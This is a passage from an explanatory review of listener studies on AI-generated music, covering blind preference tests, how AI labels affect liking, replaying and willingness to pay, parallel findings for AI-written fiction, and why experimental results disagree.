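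These students judged only melodies, written by one composer or by a custom model that imitates him. They had none of the voice, lyrics or mixing that helped listeners in *Echoes of Humanity*. A commercial song offers more clues, but in the better tests of full songs, untrained listeners were right at most about 60% of the time when they committed to an answer, unless the researchers gave them a closely matched human song for comparison.

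### Which recordings people prefer

Listeners can prefer human songs even when they can't identify a song's origin. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that tests in which listeners guess "human or AI" conflate passing for human with artistic success. Chang and Jing's students could barely identify the origin of the melodies, yet on a seven-point scale they rated the human ones 4.25 on average, the revised ones 4.01 and the raw AI ones 3.82.

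Chen and Collins (2026), an experiment included in He and Sun's review, found something similar with Japanese pop. The 101 listeners heard AI and human excerpts, some with vocals and some without, and had difficulty telling them apart. They still judged the human excerpts to be more emotionally intense. This suggests that listeners could feel a difference between the excerpts, although emotional intensity isn't the same as liking.

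Two older comparisons also favoured human music, though the generators they tested are unlikely to be used for a pop song today. Sarmento, Loth and Barthet (2024) tested 32 fans of progressive metal, who generally preferred the human compositions, although some hand-picked AI excerpts came close on particular measures. Yin, Reuben, Stepney and Collins (2023) had 50 musically knowledgeable listeners rate string quartets and piano improvisations in classical styles. The human pieces generally scored higher, and the deep-learning systems did no better overall than older algorithms. Systems of this kind produce notes, which someone else must turn into sound. According to *Echoes of Humanity*, the researchers in the metal study generated the notes themselves.

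Listeners have preferred AI music in other tests, which fits what Friedrichsen and colleagues found. Grötschla and colleagues (2025), also cited in *Echoes of Humanity*, generated AI songs to match descriptions of songs by independent artists, and participants generally preferred the AI songs. In Myndstream's experiment, 69% of the group without labels preferred the AI piece in the calm pair, but only 39% did in the upbeat pair. When asked which piece better achieved the intended mood, participants overall chose the human music 59% of the time and the AI music 34%, so some people preferred a piece that they thought achieved the mood less well. The human music in these two tests came from independent artists and an in-house composer, not from stars.

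Sound quality explains part of this disagreement, and it can favour either AI or human songs. When researchers play a model's notes through a basic virtual instrument, the result sounds flat and mechanical, and listeners may rate it below a proper recording because of the sound rather than the composition. He and Sun warn that this "MIDI-like" timbre can be mistaken for a bias against AI. Suno, by contrast, produces a finished mix, while an independent musician may have recorded at home, so the AI songs could sound more polished. Chang and Jing avoided the problem by using one instrument for everything, but this also removed most of what makes a commercial song appealing. Other researchers keep the real recordings, as in *Echoes of Humanity*, and accept that they can't control how well anyone prompted Suno or mixed the human songs.

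These comparisons also go out of date as generators improve. Participants in Myndstream's experiment heard the Suno pieces in September 2024, but the paper appeared at a conference in June 2026. Older results in AI's favour are therefore more likely to still hold than older results against it.

Listeners who don't know a song's origin often like AI songs about as much as the kind of human recordings that fill background playlists. Which they prefer depends heavily on the recordings the researchers chose, so they neither consistently prefer AI songs, as the strongest form of the popular claim holds, nor consistently reject them.

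### How wrong guesses affect liking

In a blind test, listeners' ratings are related to what they believe about the music's origin. Of the 34 people who preferred Myndstream's calm AI piece, 32 thought it was human-made, but about 26 would have thought so even if belief were unrelated to preference, because 76.5% of the whole group did. Comparing people by their guesses is fairer. Among those who guessed wrong on the calm pair, 79% preferred the AI piece, against 14% of those who guessed right. Only seven people guessed right, but the gap also appeared for the upbeat pair, at 62% against 24%, where the two groups were closer in size. Participants who said they strongly opposed AI in music still chose the AI pieces 67% of the time.

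Listeners also describe music differently depending on whether they think a human or an AI made it. In *Generating Rhythm Game Music with Jukebox* (2024), people rated excerpts by human musicians and by Jukebox, an early OpenAI music model, and gave their reasons. They used 161 positive and 19 negative words or phrases for excerpts they believed were human, and 23 positive and 199 negative ones for excerpts they believed were AI. These counts include comments from listeners who guessed wrong.

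If most guesses were correct, real differences between AI and human music could explain why melodies guessed to be human got higher ratings. Chang and Jing could rule that out by looking only at the six melodies that came straight from the model. Students gave one of these melodies 4.28 on average when they thought it was human, 3.78 when they thought it was a collaboration, and 3.41 when they thought it was AI. The 0.87 gap between "human" and "AI" guesses is twice as large as the gap between the actual human and AI melodies.

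This still doesn't prove that the guess caused the rating. Believing that AI made a melody may make it less enjoyable, but a student who finds a melody dull may also conclude that a machine wrote it. Or something in the melody, such as an ending that doesn't settle, may make the student both dislike it and suspect AI. The students guessed each melody's origin and rated it in one sitting, and Chang and Jing acknowledge that their data fit all three explanations.

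To separate the effect of belief from that of the music itself, researchers have to control what listeners believe. The Myndstream experiment did this by showing one group correct labels and another group swapped labels. The calm AI piece was preferred by 41% of listeners when it was correctly labelled and by 72% when it was labelled as human, so belief must account for some of the preference. In a third group, which saw no labels, most people mistook the piece for human and 69% preferred it, close to the 72% in the swapped-label group. More people correctly identified the upbeat pair, and there 39% of the unlabelled group preferred the AI piece, close to the 37% of those who saw correct labels. With only about 50 people in each group, the gap between no labels and correct labels could be chance, but it fits the idea that people without a label act on their own guess.

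A blind rating is thus an average across listeners with different beliefs about who wrote the song. Chang and Jing's raw AI melodies scored 3.82, with about a third of the ratings coming from students who already thought AI had written them. If that belief alone explained why those students gave lower scores, telling every student the truth would lower the average to about 3.4. The drop would be smaller if some students guessed AI because they disliked the melody. Likewise, disclosure should lower ratings most for a song like the calm piece, which three-quarters of the students took for human, and least for one that most listeners already suspect.

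## What changes when listeners are told: liking, replaying, paying or sharing?

A listener who learns that AI made a song might enjoy it less, stop playing it, refuse to pay for it or decide not to share it, and any one of these can happen without the others. Much of the disagreement over whether people like AI music only until they learn its origin arises because researchers measured different responses.

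### The experiments behind the claim

The best evidence for the claim comes from three studies that Friedrichsen and colleagues ran with German-speaking participants. The oldest, a survey of 2,000 people in two waves, 2018 and 2021, found no clear rejection of AI-composed music, but respondents were judging the idea rather than songs they had heard. The researchers recall in ProMarket that hardly anyone was thinking about AI at the time, and ChatGPT arrived only in November 2022.

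In 2024 the team turned to recordings, playing AI-generated electronic dance music to 425 people and varying whether they knew that AI had made it. Knowing did not lower their ratings of single songs or whole playlists. This was true of tracks with and without vocals.

The experiment behind the headline, also from 2024, involved 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. The songs were either human-made or AI-generated, and the researchers varied whether listeners learned the origin. The researchers asked how likely people were to listen to a song again and measured how much they would pay to hear it.

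Listeners who did not know the origin generally couldn't tell AI songs from human-made ones. They slightly preferred the AI songs but valued both equally. Disclosure reduced listeners' wish to hear an AI song again and the price they would pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. Friedrichsen and colleagues call the preference for AI songs slight in the paper's abstract, but write in ProMarket that listeners perceived these songs as "superior". They give no figures in either place for the preference or for the drops after disclosure.

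If listeners who don't know a song's origin would pay the same for AI and human songs, any drop in what they would pay after disclosure puts the AI song below a human song of undisclosed origin. The ranking on replaying also depends on the size of the drop, because the AI songs started slightly ahead. After disclosure, they could be behind the human songs, level with them or still slightly ahead.

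Friedrichsen and colleagues compared responses with and without knowledge of a song's origin, so the drop they found is a penalty for AI rather than a bonus for human work. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) found practically no such penalty in their soundtrack experiment.

The average drop in ratings probably understates the effect of disclosure on listeners who assumed the artist was human, because some listeners who weren't told will have guessed that the song was AI-generated. Suppose half of them guessed, and disclosure lowers the average rating by 0.2 points. If guessing lowers a rating as much as being told does, the whole drop comes from the other half, whose ratings fall by 0.4 points.

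The difference between pop and dance listeners agrees with the earlier dance-music experiment, in which there was no penalty. Dance fans may care less because they are used to music made on machines, but that is a guess. Results for pop are mixed, however. *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a Singapore experiment in which listeners reported stronger positive emotions when AI-generated pop songs carried an AI label than when the label credited a human. And in dance music, Kamyla Gooden stopped liking "I Run" when she learned about its voice, though she was new to the genre.

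The popular claim is a fair summary of how the pop listeners behaved but an overstatement for the dance listeners. "Prefer" refers to a slight lead that didn't extend to paying. "Until" doesn't quite fit because ProMarket describes an experiment in which the listener either received the information or didn't. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, covering the same paper, reported the fall in willingness to pay but left out the preference that came before it.

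Fiction readers show a similar pattern. For *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults read either a human-written or an AI-generated story. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had. Readers found the AI story better written and more absorbing, but they rated their story higher on both counts if they believed a human had written it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) covers the published study, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, in which 1,682 readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Together, the two effects favour a story that AI wrote but readers credit to a person. The Velvet Sundown's songs were in the same position in June 2025.

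### A label before the song, or after it

Edelblum and Poe seem to have found the opposite in *Liking Without Endorsing* (2026), which reports three experiments, a pilot study and several supplementary tests. Before listening, people expected to enjoy an AI-generated song less than a human-made one, but the difference shrank after they listened. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), the difference was gone within 60 seconds, and people rated the same AI-generated song as highly when it was labeled AI as when it was labeled "human-made".

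Comparing this with the 88% of consumers who prefer human-made music in the abstract may make the turnaround look bigger than it was. That figure doesn't distinguish a mild preference for human music from a strong dislike of AI. If most of the 88% had only a mild preference, listening didn't have to change their minds much. Edelblum and Poe are also more cautious than the university. They write that the differences "attenuate" after listening, while the university uses "disappears".

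Low expectations may have helped the AI songs. Someone who expects a clumsy imitation and hears a competent pop song could be pleasantly surprised and rate it generously. If the label also put that listener off a little, the two effects would partly cancel, and the average ratings could show no gap even though the label had affected listeners.

Edelblum and Poe followed people from their expectations about AI music to the experience of hearing it, whereas the popular claim is about people who learn a song's origin afterward. Gooden found out about the AI after hearing "I Run", and most people who came across The Velvet Sundown in a playlist also learned of it later. Listeners who are told beforehand can test a low opinion of AI music against the sound, but those told afterward can only decide what to make of having enjoyed the song.

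It is unclear whether disclosure hurts a song more before or after people hear it. A listener who already likes the song has a reason to defend it, since turning against it means admitting a mistake. But late disclosure, unlike an early label, may make the listener feel tricked, particularly if the artist had a biography and a face, and the listener may then judge the song more harshly. To find out, researchers would have to give the same disclosure to some people before a song, to others halfway through and to others afterwards, and ask all of them the same questions at the end.

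The order also affects who hears the song. People in an experiment listen because the researchers ask them to, and the gap in enjoyment closes once they have listened. People using a streaming app can skip the song, as 40% of them told Deezer they would. A label shown before people press play could therefore put off some who would have liked the song, and measuring enjoyment after listening would miss them. On the radio the song plays whether or not the presenter has mentioned AI, so Edelblum and Poe's result is a better guide to what would happen there.

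### Enjoying a song without endorsing it

Edelblum and Poe found that listeners were less willing to endorse AI music even when they enjoyed it. The University of Dayton reports a gap of 15–25% in endorsement, which means replaying the music, exploring the artist or sharing it. As a hypothetical example, if people rated their willingness to share a song at 4 out of 7 when they believed a human made it, a gap of that size would put the AI-labelled version between 3 and 3.4.

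Poe's explanation is that listeners "like it, they just don't want to be seen liking it". Embarrassment can explain why people don't share a song, but it doesn't explain well why they don't replay it, since they can listen in private. The paper offers a different explanation, which is that listeners feel conflicted when they enjoy a song but have a low opinion of AI's creativity. They can't undo their enjoyment, but they can choose not to spend more time on the song, which would reduce both replaying and sharing.

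Most of the apparent disagreement between the two teams disappears when enjoyment is separated from endorsement. Friedrichsen and colleagues use the broad word "appreciation" in their abstract, but the measure they report in ProMarket is how likely people say they are to listen again, which Edelblum and Poe count as endorsement. Both teams found that people are less inclined to return to a song when they know AI made it. The teams may still disagree about whether those people enjoy the song less while it plays, and on that point the German dance-music experiment supports Edelblum and Poe.

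Streaming services pay by share of plays, so a song that everyone enjoys once and nobody replays will earn very little. If the 15–25% shortfall in stated willingness carried over completely to streams, a song that would have earned $1,000 would earn $750–$850. This assumes all its listeners know the origin and do exactly what they told the researchers they would, and neither is likely.

Friedrichsen and colleagues argue in ProMarket, based on their result on willingness to pay, that the royalty pool may shrink if listeners find only music labelled as AI-generated on streaming services. But subscribers don't buy songs one at a time, so the pool would shrink only if people cancelled or moved to a cheaper plan. Lower willingness to pay for a single song doesn't show how many would. The researchers add that a significant share of royalties may still go to human musicians if listeners can easily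 find music they know people made. That is easier to believe, since it requires only that subscribers shift some of their plays, as the replay result would predict.

### Why writing keeps the penalty

Edelblum and Poe repeated their test with poetry, which people often compare to song lyrics. This time the gap didn't close, and readers still gave lower ratings to poems they believed AI had written. The researchers suggest that music acts directly on feelings, so who made it matters less once the sound starts, while judging a poem takes more thought, including thought about the author.

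There is much more evidence that the penalty on writing persists after people read the text. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. All were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. Each participant read a short text credited either to AI or to a person, and in all but one of the experiments the text came from AI. Participants rated the text lower when it was credited to AI, even though the person credited was usually "a participant in a prior study" and not a famous novelist. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

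In 15 of the 16 experiments, readers gave the AI-credited text a lower score on at least one of the main ratings (quality, creativity, enjoyment or overall appeal). The effect is consistent but small for any single reader. In the first experiment, with 1,342 participants, the paper's *Online Appendix* gives correlations between the AI credit and the ratings of about −0.07 for enjoyment and quality and −0.09 for creativity, which correspond to differences of 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the one who believed the poet was human would have enjoyed the poem more in about 54 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the credit made no difference.

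The German dance-music experiment could easily have missed an effect this small. If its 425 participants had split evenly into informed and uninformed groups and each had given one rating, it would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.14 standard deviations. Its result rules out a large penalty on dance music but not one the size of the penalty on ChatGPT's poems.

Raj and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty. They varied whether stories were told in the first or third person and whether the characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots. Some readers first saw an article about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities. Others judged a text on its coherence instead of its artistry. The researchers also gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. None of this reliably changed the result.

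Some of these attempts seemed to work at first. In an experiment with 2,739 readers, the penalty on creativity and enjoyment was smaller for stories about aliens, but the same researchers didn't find this advantage in a similar experiment with 3,510 readers. Giving the AI a human identity made the penalty worse in one experiment and had no detectable effect in two repeats. The contrasts in the music studies need the same caution. The difference between pop and dance comes from two experiments by one team, and Edelblum and Poe's contrast between songs and poems comes from comparing three experiments on music with a parallel test on poetry.

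Some evidence also goes against their explanation for that contrast. If strong feeling makes readers forget the author, an AI credit should hurt emotional writing less than neutral writing. Raj and colleagues tested poems and prose with positive, negative and neutral content on 2,755 readers and found no sign of this. For texts with negative emotions, the penalty on quality was if anything larger, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This is only weak evidence against Edelblum and Poe, since reading about grief is very different from hearing a singer's voice break. Raj and colleagues' experiments included no music, and Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, lists music among the fields where the reaction could be different.

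Readers rated stories lower when they were credited to a person using AI, by about as much as when they were credited to AI alone. In their last experiment, Raj and colleagues used five winning stories from a Writer's Digest competition, dated 2018 to 2022, which people presumably wrote without AI. They credited each story to a person, to an AI model or to a person using an AI model. Compared with the human credit, the AI credit lowered the story's appeal by 0.393 points and the shared credit by 0.390. A musician who used AI for a small part of a song might take this as a reason not to disclose it. But the shared credit didn't explain what the AI had done, and readers could assume that it had done nearly everything. In Deezer's survey, people objected less to AI for producing, mixing or mastering than to AI for a whole track, so listeners might respond better to a more specific credit.

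Whenever Raj and colleagues asked how authentic a text seemed, readers found AI-credited texts less authentic. Among readers who gave the same authenticity score, those who saw the AI credit rated the text no lower than the others did. The researchers treat lower perceived authenticity as their main explanation for the penalty. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because they assigned the credits at random but only measured authenticity. A reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may also call it inauthentic.

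### Money and mixed feelings

Songs and writing differ on more than the ratings:

| Response to learning of AI | Songs | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment expected beforehand | Lower (*Liking Without Endorsing*) | Not measured by Raj and colleagues |
| Ratings afterwards | Little or no gap (*Liking Without Endorsing*); no fall for dance music (Friedrichsen and colleagues) | Lower in 15 of 16 experiments (Raj and colleagues) |
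| Replaying | Lower in both studies, mainly among pop listeners in the German one | Not measured by Raj and colleagues |
| Sharing or exploring the artist | Lower (University of Dayton) | Not measured by Raj and colleagues |
| Paying | Lower, mainly among pop listeners (Friedrichsen and colleagues) | No detectable change in one experiment (Raj and colleagues) |
| Mixed feelings | Listeners felt conflict (*Liking Without Endorsing*) | No increase in two experiments (Raj and colleagues) |

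Willingness to pay did not follow the ratings in either column. Listeners who rated AI songs about as highly as human ones would pay less for them, while readers who rated AI texts lower seemed no less willing to pay. The evidence on writing is thin. Raj and colleagues let 864 readers give up a $0.10 bonus to read another text, and the AI credit made no detectable difference to how many did. With about 430 readers under each credit, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of five percentage points. It was also the one experiment in which the AI credit alone did not lower the text's appeal, so readers had less dislike than usual to act on. Abel and Johnson ran a stricter test, asking readers to give up money or working time to finish a story.

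The two studies also define mixed feelings differently. Raj and colleagues had readers score a text's good qualities on a four-point scale while ignoring the bad ones, and then the reverse. They combined the positive score P and the negative score N with a standard formula:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The result is high when both scores are high and close together. Rating the good qualities 4 and the bad ones 1 gives −0.5, while rating both 3 gives 3. In experiments with 423 and 1,280 readers, crediting the text to AI lowered its appeal but didn't raise this number.

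Edelblum and Poe describe a conflict between enjoying a song and believing that AI can't be properly creative. A listener can feel it without hearing anything wrong with the song, so the formula, which only weighs a work's good qualities against its bad ones, wouldn't measure it. The conflict also requires that the listener still enjoy the song after learning that AI made it, as when someone is humming it an hour later. A reader who finds a story dull after seeing that ChatGPT wrote it wouldn't feel this conflict.

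## Does an AI label lower the rating of the same recording?

Edelblum and Poe's listeners rated a song about as highly under an AI label as under a human one. Other music experiments using identical audio have had mixed results. In some, listeners rated a recording clearly lower when they thought AI had made it. In others they rated it the same, and in one they reported slightly happier feelings about it.

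### Experiments that found a penalty

Much of the later work builds on *AI composer bias* (2023), a series of studies by Shank and colleagues. In the first study, people heard excerpts of electronic and classical music, rated how much they liked each one and said whether they thought an AI or a human had composed it. They suspected AI more often in the electronic music, and they gave lower ratings to the excerpts they thought were by AI. Like the result from Chang and Jing's students, this can't show that the suspicion caused the lower ratings, so the researchers next played electronic music and told participants that an AI or a human had composed it. What participants were told made no difference to how much they liked the music.

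Shank and colleagues thought this was because electronic music already sounds artificial, so an AI credit isn't surprising. They tried again with classical excerpts that sounded human, and people liked the music less when they believed an AI had composed it. Humans had made all of the music, so people were marking down pieces that had been falsely labeled. A musician whose song a detection tool wrongly flags as AI is in the same position.

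Ansani, Koehler, Giombini and colleagues (2025), in *AI performer bias*, tested the effect of an AI performer instead of an AI composer. They showed 120 people videos of three classical piano performances, each in two versions with the same sound. In one version a professional pianist pretended to play. In the other the piano played by itself, and the researchers said an AI was responsible. Viewers rated the pianist's version as more likeable, more engaging, more positive in emotion and higher in quality, regardless of their musical training.

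When the researchers asked what differences people had noticed between the two versions, people described differences in rhythm, tempo, dynamics and dissonance, none of which existed. The question implied that there was something to notice, so some people may have made up an answer to be helpful. But the responses also suggest that a listener who says an AI track "sounds lifeless" may be reporting what they expected to hear.

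However, these videos differed in more than their labels, since one version showed a person playing and the other showed nobody. Watching a pianist is part of the pleasure of a recital, so some of the gap may come from a preference for having someone to watch. A listener with headphones who sees only a small "AI" tag on the screen gets a much weaker cue.

*Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (Agudo, Arrese and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that used only AI-made work. In the first, 249 people recruited through WhatsApp groups in Spain watched a video of piano improvisation and a painting that took shape in time with it. The researchers credited the work to an AI for 115 of them and to two named human artists for the other 134. On scales from 0 to 10, the group given the human credit rated the artists' sensitivity at 5.84 and their own emotion at 4.09. The group given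 the AI credit gave ratings of 4.03 and 3.17.

The second experiment used only music, a single piece, and split 250 people evenly. The researchers told one half that an AI had composed and performed it. They told the other half only that an artist had, because the word "human" might have made people suspicious. The results depended on the question:

| Rating in the second experiment | "An artist" | "An AI" | Gap in standard deviations |
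|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the artist (0–10) | 6.90 | 5.53 | 0.66 |
| Quality of the piece (0–10) | 7.33 | 6.33 | 0.55 |
| Emotion felt, several questions (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.90 | 0.22 |
| Emotion felt, one question (0–10) | 5.58 | 5.18 | 0.18 |

The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around the average, so the last column allows a comparison between scales. The fall in quality ratings is large for an experiment of this kind. The falls in emotion ratings are small, and chance could explain the smallest. Agudo and colleagues report the 0.22 gap as statistically significant, but they used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the direction they had predicted. The gap would not be significant on the more usual two-sided test, where chance alone would produce a gap this big about 9% of the time.

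At the end, Agudo and colleagues reversed what they had told each group about the music's origin. People who first believed the artist was human and then learned it was an AI lowered their rating of the artist's sensitivity by 0.65 standard deviations. People told the reverse did not change their rating. Neither group changed its report of the emotion the music had evoked.

This study comes close to the situation in the popular claim, because half the participants heard a piece believing that a person had made it and learned afterwards that AI had. They then thought less of the artist, but their reports of what they had felt did not change. However, they had answered the same question about their feelings a few minutes earlier, and some may have repeated their answer to avoid contradicting themselves.

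Tubadji, Huang and Webber (2021) used a similar order but got a different result. According to *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, their participants rated the same pieces before and after learning the true origin and rated the AI pieces less favourably, with music experts more critical than other participants.

### Experiments that found no penalty

Chia, Hartanto and Tong (2025) used songs much closer to what people hear on streaming services. They generated eight pop songs with Suno from the prompt "pop genre, happy and chill", four with female and four with male vocals. According to Hedrih, 64 students in Singapore, aged 20 on average, heard 30 seconds from the chorus of each. Every student heard four songs credited to AI and four credited to humans, under invented names such as TuneSoft and Victoria Moore. The credits were assigned at random. The AI credit didn't lower the students'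 liking, their wish to hear the song again or their likelihood of buying it. It increased their positive emotions, including happiness, interest, awe and energy.

The rise in happiness is weak evidence that an AI label makes people happier, because it was the one positive result among about seven kinds of response compared. Even if the label had no effect, seven independent comparisons would produce at least one "significant" difference about 30% of the time. The true figure is lower because these responses overlap. The experiment is better evidence that the label did not greatly harm listeners' responses to these songs.

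The researchers also dropped 26 of the original 90 students, some for not paying attention and some for guessing the study's purpose. Dropping the guessers is sensible, since they may have answered to please or resist the researchers, but it could also have removed the students who thought hardest about the AI credit.

*Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers preregistered their design and hypotheses. In May 2025 they recruited 400 English speakers in the United States and Britain, and told them the study was about music and memory. Each person heard three songs and, before each one, read a short description of who had created and performed it. The creator was always a human musician for half the participants and always an AI model for the other half. The researchers were mainly interested in morality, so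 one description portrayed good behaviour, one bad and one neither. For instance, one musician had bullied young artists who came looking for a mentor, and one AI model wrote songs to comfort grieving people in clinics.

The researchers chose three songs in a singer-songwriter style, translated the lyrics into Norwegian so that their meaning could not affect the ratings, and had Norwegian singers record them. They then replaced the singers' voices with cloned ones. People wrote and played the music, and AI supplied the sound of the voice, so neither description was quite true. According to its makers, "I Run" was a similar mixture.

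In this experiment, crediting a song to AI had no statistically detectable effect on any of the eight measures, which covered liking, beauty, creativity, feeling moved, feeling connected and three groups of emotions. A description of the creator's bad behaviour lowered liking by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and the drop was about as large when the creator was an AI.

However, among people who read the neutral descriptions, ratings on all seven favourable measures were lower with the AI credit, including by 4.1 points for liking, 5.7 for beauty, 4.1 for creativity and 4.3 for feeling moved. These measures come from the same 400 people, so they aren't seven separate pieces of evidence, and averaging over the moral and immoral descriptions shrinks the gap in liking to about 3 points. For liking under the neutral description, the data are compatible with anything from a penalty of 10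 points to a bonus of 2. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their test of the AI credit may have been too weak. They also wonder whether people in the AI group were judging the humans who built the model, since the description of the comforting AI, for example, mentioned a team of university researchers.

Older experiments also found no penalty. Pasquier and colleagues (2016) played people live recordings of string quartet pieces, some by human composers and some by computer programs. Information about the composer had no significant effect. In a later study from the same group, described in Metacreation Lab's *Human Bias Against AI Composed Music*, Zlatkov, Ens and Pasquier (2023) gave 163 people ten excerpts each, five by humans and five by computers. When people ranked the excerpts after learning which was which, they showed no bias against the computer-composed ones. Knowing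 more about computers didn't change this.

Moura and Maw (2021) combined a survey with an experiment. According to He and Sun, the 446 people surveyed had a fairly negative attitude to AI-composed music, and professionals were the most negative. But when 86 people heard AI-composed songs credited to either a human or an AI, the credit didn't consistently change what they thought of the songs. Five years later, Edelblum and Poe found the same gap between people's opinions of AI music and their responses when listening to it.

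### A penalty for AI, or a bonus for people?

Most of these experiments compared only an AI credit with a human one, so the gap in ratings could be a penalty for AI or a bonus for people. The soundtrack experiment in *Perception of AI-Generated Music* suggests a bonus. Each participant heard 18 of 76 instrumental excerpts, all made with the AI generators Suno or Stable Audio. On a scale from 1 to 5, average liking was 3.15 with a soundtrack credit, 2.87 with an AI credit and 2.89 with no credit. If the bonus is real, a musician who uses an AI label would lose only the higher rating that a human credit would have brought.

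The evidence for a bonus has a weakness, though, because the 59 people without a credit knew they would hear both human and AI music. They also had to rate each of the 18 excerpts from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human), and their answers averaged 3.26, slightly towards the AI end. Suspicion may have lowered their ratings of the music, and they liked the excerpts they thought more human better. If suspecting AI lowers ratings about as much as being told, the AI penalty was the same for the group without a credit and the group told the music was AI, and only the soundtrack group avoided it.

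The word "soundtrack" implied a human composer, but many people also associate film music with films they enjoyed, which Stammer and colleagues list as a limitation. A plain credit such as "composed by a person" might have raised ratings less. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare an AI credit and a plain human credit with a group told nothing about AI, using a cover story like Fleckenstein's.

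Stammer and colleagues conclude that attitudes to AI matter more than composer information. After they adjusted for age, personality, taste in music and attitudes to AI, the soundtrack credit's advantage over the AI credit was 0.21 and no longer statistically significant. But 0.21 is not much smaller than the unadjusted 0.28, and the plausible range runs from just below zero to 0.43, so their data don't rule out a real label effect. Any such effect was small compared with that of the generator. People liked Suno's excerpts 0.59 points more than Stable Audio's, about twice the largest gap between any two credits.

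### Why the results disagree

The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | People | Music | Credits each person saw | Result of the AI credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shank and colleagues | 136–399 in each of five | Human-made, electronic or classical | One or both, depending on the experiment | Lower liking for classical, no change for electronic |
| Ansani and colleagues | 120 | Classical piano on video | Both | Lower liking and quality |
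| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | 250 | One AI-made instrumental | One | Lower quality, little change in emotion |
| Chia and colleagues | 64 | Eight Suno pop songs | Both | No fall, more positive emotion |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | 400 | Three pop songs with cloned voices | One | No detectable change |
| Stammer and colleagues | 178 | 76 AI-made instrumentals | One | Lower than "soundtrack", same as no credit |

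Genre is the explanation researchers mention most. Shank and colleagues found a penalty for classical music and none for electronic music. Friedrichsen and colleagues' null result for dance music, which they summarise in ProMarket, is consistent with this. The explanation is plausible because people expect a pianist or a composer behind a sonata.

Shank and colleagues tested the two genres in separate experiments, which weakens the comparison. A penalty that reaches statistical significance in one experiment but not in another may still be about the same size in both. Pasquier's string quartets, also classical music, received no penalty. Stammer and colleagues tested 15 styles, from bossa nova to doom metal, within one experiment and found no sign that the effect of the credit varied by style. They had only about five excerpts in each style, so they could have detected only large differences.

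A genre's tradition may influence bias against AI more than its sound does. Déguernel, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2022) found signs of this bias among people who play Irish folk music, for whom a tune belongs to a community and its history. Someone at a dance club may have no such reason to care who made the track. If so, the effect of an AI label within a genre depends on the listener, and the label could lower ratings of the same ballad more among its devoted fans than among people who hear it in a supermarket.

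Vocals don't fully explain which experiments found a penalty for the AI label. Agudo, Ansani and Shank found penalties with instrumental music, while Chia and Fleckenstein found none with sung music, perhaps because a voice wins listeners over so quickly that they forget the label. But Friedrichsen's experiment found no penalty for dance music with or without vocals, and Pasquier's found none for instrumental quartets. Of these studies, only Friedrichsen's played the same songs with and without a singer under both AI and human credits. Fleckenstein's listeners also couldn't understand the lyrics, and an AI label might hurt a song more when the lyrics describe something the singer never went through, such as a divorce.

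A label can only affect listeners who believe it. If an AI credit lowers a song's rating by 0.5 points among those who believe it, but three listeners in ten don't, the average penalty falls to 0.35. Ansani's self-playing piano left little room for doubt, which may be one reason for its clear result. Fleckenstein and colleagues chose their most convincing descriptions from 18 candidates in a pilot study with 52 people, but those people read the descriptions without hearing any music. Participants in the main experiment did not have to say whether they believed that AI had made the song. Only 16 guessed what the study was about, and excluding them changed the results little. This suggests that the cover story about memory worked, but it doesn't show whether the other participants believed the credit.

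Doubts about the human credit also shrink the rating gap. All of Chia's songs came from Suno, and a student who recognised its sound would not have believed the credit to "Victoria Moore". That student would have thought the songs on both sides of the comparison were AI-generated, leaving no gap to measure.

**Seeing both labels** affects how listeners respond. A person who hears one song labeled human-made and the next labeled AI-made will almost certainly notice the contrast, and may start to wonder what the AI song lacks. Fleckenstein and colleagues note that the effects Shank found were stronger in the experiments where each person saw both labels.

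The other reason is that some people rate everything at 80 and others rate everything at 40. This spread blurs any comparison between two different groups, but it cancels out when each person's ratings are compared with their own. In *Moral echoes*, everyone read about both good and bad behaviour, but each person saw the AI credit in only one form. The margin of error for the effect of bad behaviour on liking was therefore about half as wide as the one for the AI credit.

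Each design resembles a different kind of real listening. Someone scrolling through a playlist with a few AI-tagged tracks is in the same position as Chia's students, while a radio listener who reads about Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" learns the origin of only one song. Neither design explains the disagreement by itself, since Agudo found a large fall in quality ratings with one credit per person and Chia found no penalty with two.

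The label's effect also depends on the outcome measured, and is usually larger for quality than for listeners' own emotional response. In Agudo's experiment, crediting the same piece to AI lowered ratings of its quality by 0.55 standard deviations, but listeners' ratings of their own emotion by only about 0.2. According to He and Sun, Shank's credits affected liking and quality more consistently than how pleasant or exciting the music felt. Ansani's viewers felt about equally excited by both versions. In a 2014 experiment by Friedman and Taylor, telling people that a computer rather than a human had composed happy music lowered liking and quality ratings but not enjoyment or interest, as Fleckenstein and colleagues recount. Dunham's experiment is an exception, because people who believed the music was AI-generated reported less intense emotion.

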